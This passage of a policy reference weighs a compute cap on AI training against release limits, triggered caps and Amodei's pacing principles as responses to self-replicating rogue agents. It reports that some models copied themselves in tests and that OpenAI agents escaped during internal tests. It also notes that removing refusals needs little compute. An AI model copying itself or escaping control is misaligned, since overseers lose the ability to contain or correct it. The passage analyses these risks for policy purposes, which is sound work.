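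| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 0.65 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Phi-4 | 14.7 billion | 10 trillion | 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
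| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |

On these estimates, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed every model in the table. Even a cap of 10^24 would have allowed Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which copied itself in some of the Palisade tests. The estimates are rough and leave out the later stages of training. If Alibaba used twice as many tokens as assumed, training would have taken more than 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and just over 10^25 for Qwen3.6-27B.

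The table somewhat understates what a cap could have done, because developers often train small models on text that larger ones generated. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on such text. If a strict cap had taken effect before the larger models existed, the small ones would probably have been worse. But the larger models now exist, and the MIRI draft lets people keep using them.

### A strict cap is hard to enforce

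A cap would have to be close to 10^24 FLOP to affect models like these, and a developer could break a cap that low with fairly little equipment. A thousand H100 chips running at half their top speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 days, at a cost of about $1.1 million, assuming $2 an hour per chip. The same chips would need almost eight months to reach 10^25, more than six years to reach 10^26 and 63 years to reach 10^27.

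According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden centre a tenth of that size could break the strict cap within a month. Ownership records help but are incomplete. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a particular company, and a violator would need only about 1,000 of the remaining 4.5 million.

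New chips are much easier to control than existing ones. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore predicts that, as the cap falls, the search for hidden existing chips will fail before the tracking of new ones.

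To close this gap, the MIRI draft would require governments to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days and to let inspectors check what it runs. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

This register might do more against rogue agents than the cap itself, because an inspector who checks what a registered machine is running could notice an unauthorised copy. But governments could set one up without limiting training, so its benefits don't count in favour of a cap. The register would miss machines with one or a few chips, and a single chip is enough to run Qwen3.6-27B.

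### What a cap would leave in place

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Many of these are open-weight models, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using them. A cap on training compute would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

The draft would let people modify those models considerably. Anyone could use up to 10^22 FLOP without permission, which is enough to train a model with 27 billion parameters on about 62 billion tokens of new text, or roughly half a million books. Making a model stop refusing requests takes far less compute. Developers could also keep improving harnesses, which the limit doesn't cover.

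Better training methods would also weaken a cap. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model as capable as Qwen3.6-27B would fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 19 months. If a really dangerous model needs 10^27 FLOP today, it would fit under a cap of 10^25 in just over four years and under a cap of 10^24 in just over six. AI now does part of the research, so progress could be faster.

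Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would make training more efficient, though they regret this. They think a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Restricting what those people may study is much more intrusive than limiting data centres, but without that restriction the cap would only postpone the danger.

### Attackers and defenders under a cap

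A cap would hold back defenders as well as rogue agents. Companies would stop getting better models for finding software flaws, spotting intruders and repairing networks. If some country or criminal group secretly trained a stronger model, defenders who had obeyed the cap would have only older tools to use against it.

If everyone obeyed the cap, it could favour defenders. They would keep today's best closed models, while rogue agents would have only today's open-weight ones. Attackers now get better models every few months, and each one can find flaws that the last one missed. If the models stopped improving, defenders could gradually repair everything those models can exploit. If they removed 30% of the remaining weaknesses each year, about 17% would be left after five years.

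This advantage depends on keeping the closed models' weights secret. A single leak would give rogue agents an equally good model, and the cap would then prevent defenders from training a better one. The advantage also does little to protect machines that nobody maintains.

### The best case for a cap

A cap is much easier to justify as a way to keep rogue agents weak than as a way to stop them from replicating. Rogue agents depend on people to develop better models, so a cap that stopped those models from improving would also stop the agents from improving, however many copies there were.

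Unlike most alternatives, a training-compute cap would block every route by which a strong model could get loose. If the model is never trained, nobody can publish it, steal it or lose control of it. Tests and safeguards can fail, and one failure may be enough to let a model that can copy itself spread.

A cap would also allow more time for safety measures, especially slow ones such as laws on device security, and for research. Amodei argued in September that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

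On this view, it doesn't matter much that Qwen3.6-27B would survive the cap. Governments would accept a weak, persistent population of rogue agents as a nuisance to avoid a strong one. A cap of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP might be enough, and it would be easier to enforce than one of 10^24. But nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a model that could turn such a population into a catastrophe. Some downloadable models can already build sophisticated attacks, so the margin may be small.

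### When a cap would be worth its cost

The first section of this reference gave the benefit of a cap as P × E × H. The cap is justified if this is greater than its cost, C:

P × E × H > C.

Let P be the probability that rogue agents cause a catastrophe in the next ten years if governments and companies take the cheaper measures but don't impose a cap. Let E be the share of that risk the cap would remove, and H the size of the harm from such a catastrophe.

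Nobody has good estimates of the values below, so all of them are invented except the harm in the first row, which follows Amodei's warning of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The cap is assumed to cost $5 trillion over ten years, or about 0.4% of world output in that time.

| Case | H | P | E | Benefit | Worth $5 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A huge botnet | $300 billion | 50% | 50% | $75 billion | No |
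| Coordinated attacks on many countries | $10 trillion | 20% | 30% | $600 billion | No |
| Lasting loss of control | $2,000 trillion | 5% | 30% | $30 trillion | Yes |
| The same, but cheaper measures work very well | $2,000 trillion | 0.5% | 30% | $3 trillion | No |
| The same, but the cap misses most dangerous models | $2,000 trillion | 5% | 2% | $2 trillion | No |

In the botnet case, the cap would cost more than the damage it prevented, however likely that damage was. Even if the damage were certain to recur every year for ten years and the cap prevented all of it, the benefit would be $3 trillion. On these figures, self-replicating agents justify a cap only if they could do far more harm than a cybercrime wave.

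For a lasting loss of control, the verdict changes at a probability of about 0.8%. Two well-informed people could easily disagree about whether the real probability is 0.5% or 5%. Even if they agreed on it, they could disagree about E, because one expects rogue agents to use small models that the cap allows and the other expects them to need large ones.

Counting the loss of all future generations would make H much larger. If H were a hundred times larger, a probability of less than 0.01% would be enough to justify the cap. But this kind of reasoning can justify almost anything. It would also support building advanced AI as quickly as possible if there were a tiny chance that AI could prevent extinction from another cause.

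The calculation should also include disasters the cap could cause. The MIRI draft allows countries to disrupt AI projects that break the rules, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and moving to harsher means if necessary. In the third row, the cap lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points. If enforcing it created a 1% chance of a war as bad as that catastrophe, the net benefit would fall from $30 trillion to $10 trillion.

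The benefits lost to a cap are as uncertain as the danger. Existing models would stay in use, so the world would lose only what better ones would have added, but that could be a great deal. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if better AI would have prevented 1% of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean about six million more deaths. The MIRI draft treaty would permit exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars. These would reduce the loss if specialised systems can do the work, but not if the cures require the general models that the treaty bans.

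Scher and colleagues acknowledge other costs. The agreement would hurt industry and financial markets, give up America's lead in AI, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. It would also create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, although they think the race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny. They would accept these costs for decades if necessary. Their case depends on a 10% chance of extinction from AI in general, and rogue replication accounts for only part of that risk.

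### Limiting the release of weights

If rogue agents depend on published models, governments could restrict publication instead of training. This would slow the upgrades that rogue agents get without training models themselves. Companies could still build stronger closed models, and defenders could use them, so society would give up much less than under a cap.

Governments could require developers to wait before publishing models with strong hacking or replication skills, which may make a complete ban on open weights unnecessary. Open-weight models currently match the best closed ones after about four to seven months. If a rule extended that gap to 18 months, defenders would have about another year to fix the flaws that the next published model could exploit.

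A limit on releasing model weights would have to apply almost everywhere, because one developer in one country can give a model to the whole world. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law would do little. A release limit also wouldn't protect against theft, which becomes more attractive as closed models improve relative to open ones. And inspectors have a better chance of stopping a forbidden training run than a forbidden upload, because a large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, while a developer can publish weights in minutes.

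A limit would reduce the benefits of open weights. Researchers can examine the models directly, small companies can build on them cheaply, and hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to an outside company. Much of the research on self-replication also used open-weight models. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have disagreed about open-source AI all year.

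A limit on model releases targets rogue replication more directly than a compute cap, because it covers the models that rogue agents can most easily get. A cap gives better protection if the main danger is a closed model escaping or being stolen.

### A cap that starts after a warning

Governments could also agree on a cap now but apply it only if tests reveal a specified danger, which would avoid most of the cost if the danger never appeared. If there is a 20% chance that the tests will trigger the cap, its expected cost falls from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, plus the cost of testing and inspection. Suppose the delay also halves the share of the risk that the cap removes, from 30% to 15%. With a harm of $2,000 trillion, the triggered cap is worth having if P is above 0.33%, compared with 0.83% for an immediate cap.

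A triggered cap therefore looks better when the danger is unlikely, provided the test works and the governments keep their promise. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can design such a test. They would rather stop too early than too late, and they warn that AI chips become harder to track as more of them spread around the world.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of trigger. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A lower loss means a better model. Companies would not go below an agreed loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

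Limiting pretraining loss has an important advantage over limiting FLOP. A better training method produces a lower loss from the same amount of computation, so it would use up part of the allowance instead of escaping the limit. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems, among other things. Rogue agents would need those skills, so two models with the same pretraining loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer and copy themselves there.

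A trigger for rogue agents would therefore have to include direct tests of hacking and replication against realistic defences. A company could use a low pretraining loss as the signal to begin those tests.

### Amodei's alternative to a pause

At the end of November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. The essay proposes five principles for American law instead:

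1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
4. Companies would wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
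5. The law would limit how fast AI advances across the industry. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, it would block the training or use of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. It has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November until at least January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

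These rules address the incidents of 2026 more directly than a cap would. OpenAI's agents escaped during internal tests, where an independent evaluator might have noticed the messages that the company's leaders failed to understand. The MIRI cap would still have let companies run the same tests with their existing models.

The rules apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would do less about rogue agents that run on open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of unsafe models. Governments could do this with a closed model, but not with one whose weights have already been published.

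Amodei's plan includes some indirect protection. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he also wants to stop exports of AI chips to China, protect model weights better, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and less to steal. If so, slower progress at the frontier would also delay the open-weight models that rogue agents could use.

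The delay might be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Its six-week delay in training would gain only two or three days, partly because its research continues in the meantime. These are medians from a very uncertain model. A few months would be enough to repair widely used software but far too short to replace the world's insecure devices.

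Lifland wants to go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland also favours limiting the total compute a company spends on AI research. Unlike a cap on each model, this would cover the experiments that make training more efficient.

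| Measure | Effect on open-weight models already published | Effect on future open-weight models | Effect on closed models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict compute cap | None, apart from limits on further training | Keeps them weak for some years | Stops larger ones | Very high cost; hard to enforce |
| Limit on releasing weights | None | Delays or prevents publication | None | One country can undermine it |
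| Cap triggered by tests | None | Depends on a timely warning | Stops larger ones after the trigger | The test may fail or come too late |
| Amodei's five principles | None | Slows them indirectly | More testing, supervision and delay | Short delay; limited to frontier companies |

None of the measures in the table affects the models that have already copied themselves in tests. Against those, only better defences help.

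### Objections from both directions

Some opponents think Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic more than the public. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to regulate in the industry's own interest, for instance with rules that only large companies can afford to follow. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down.

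A company can slow down on its own without permission, and Anthropic has since done so to some extent. But as Amodei argues in the November essay, one cautious company can't prevent another from building a dangerous model, and a single defector could put the public at risk. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could also violate competition law, which is one reason they want the government involved. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the United States for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

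The worry about capture applies even to a strict cap that the leading companies would not want. The MIRI draft would forbid them from training larger models, but they could keep selling the models they already have, while no newcomer could train a rival of the same size. A decades-long cap could therefore give a few companies lasting control of the best AI in legal use. Governments could respond by regulating these companies' prices or requiring them to license their models to others.

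Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while urging others to be careful, and he considers its safety standards woefully inadequate. But he supports Amodei's demands that states stay free to pass stricter laws and companies stay liable for harm they carelessly cause. Liability is a poor remedy for rogue replication, because victims may never learn whose model attacked them, and a court can't collect damages from an agent with no owner.

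Even the modest version faces political resistance. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. A global cap would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet, and propose starting with smaller steps that build trust between countries, such as sharing information about AI projects.
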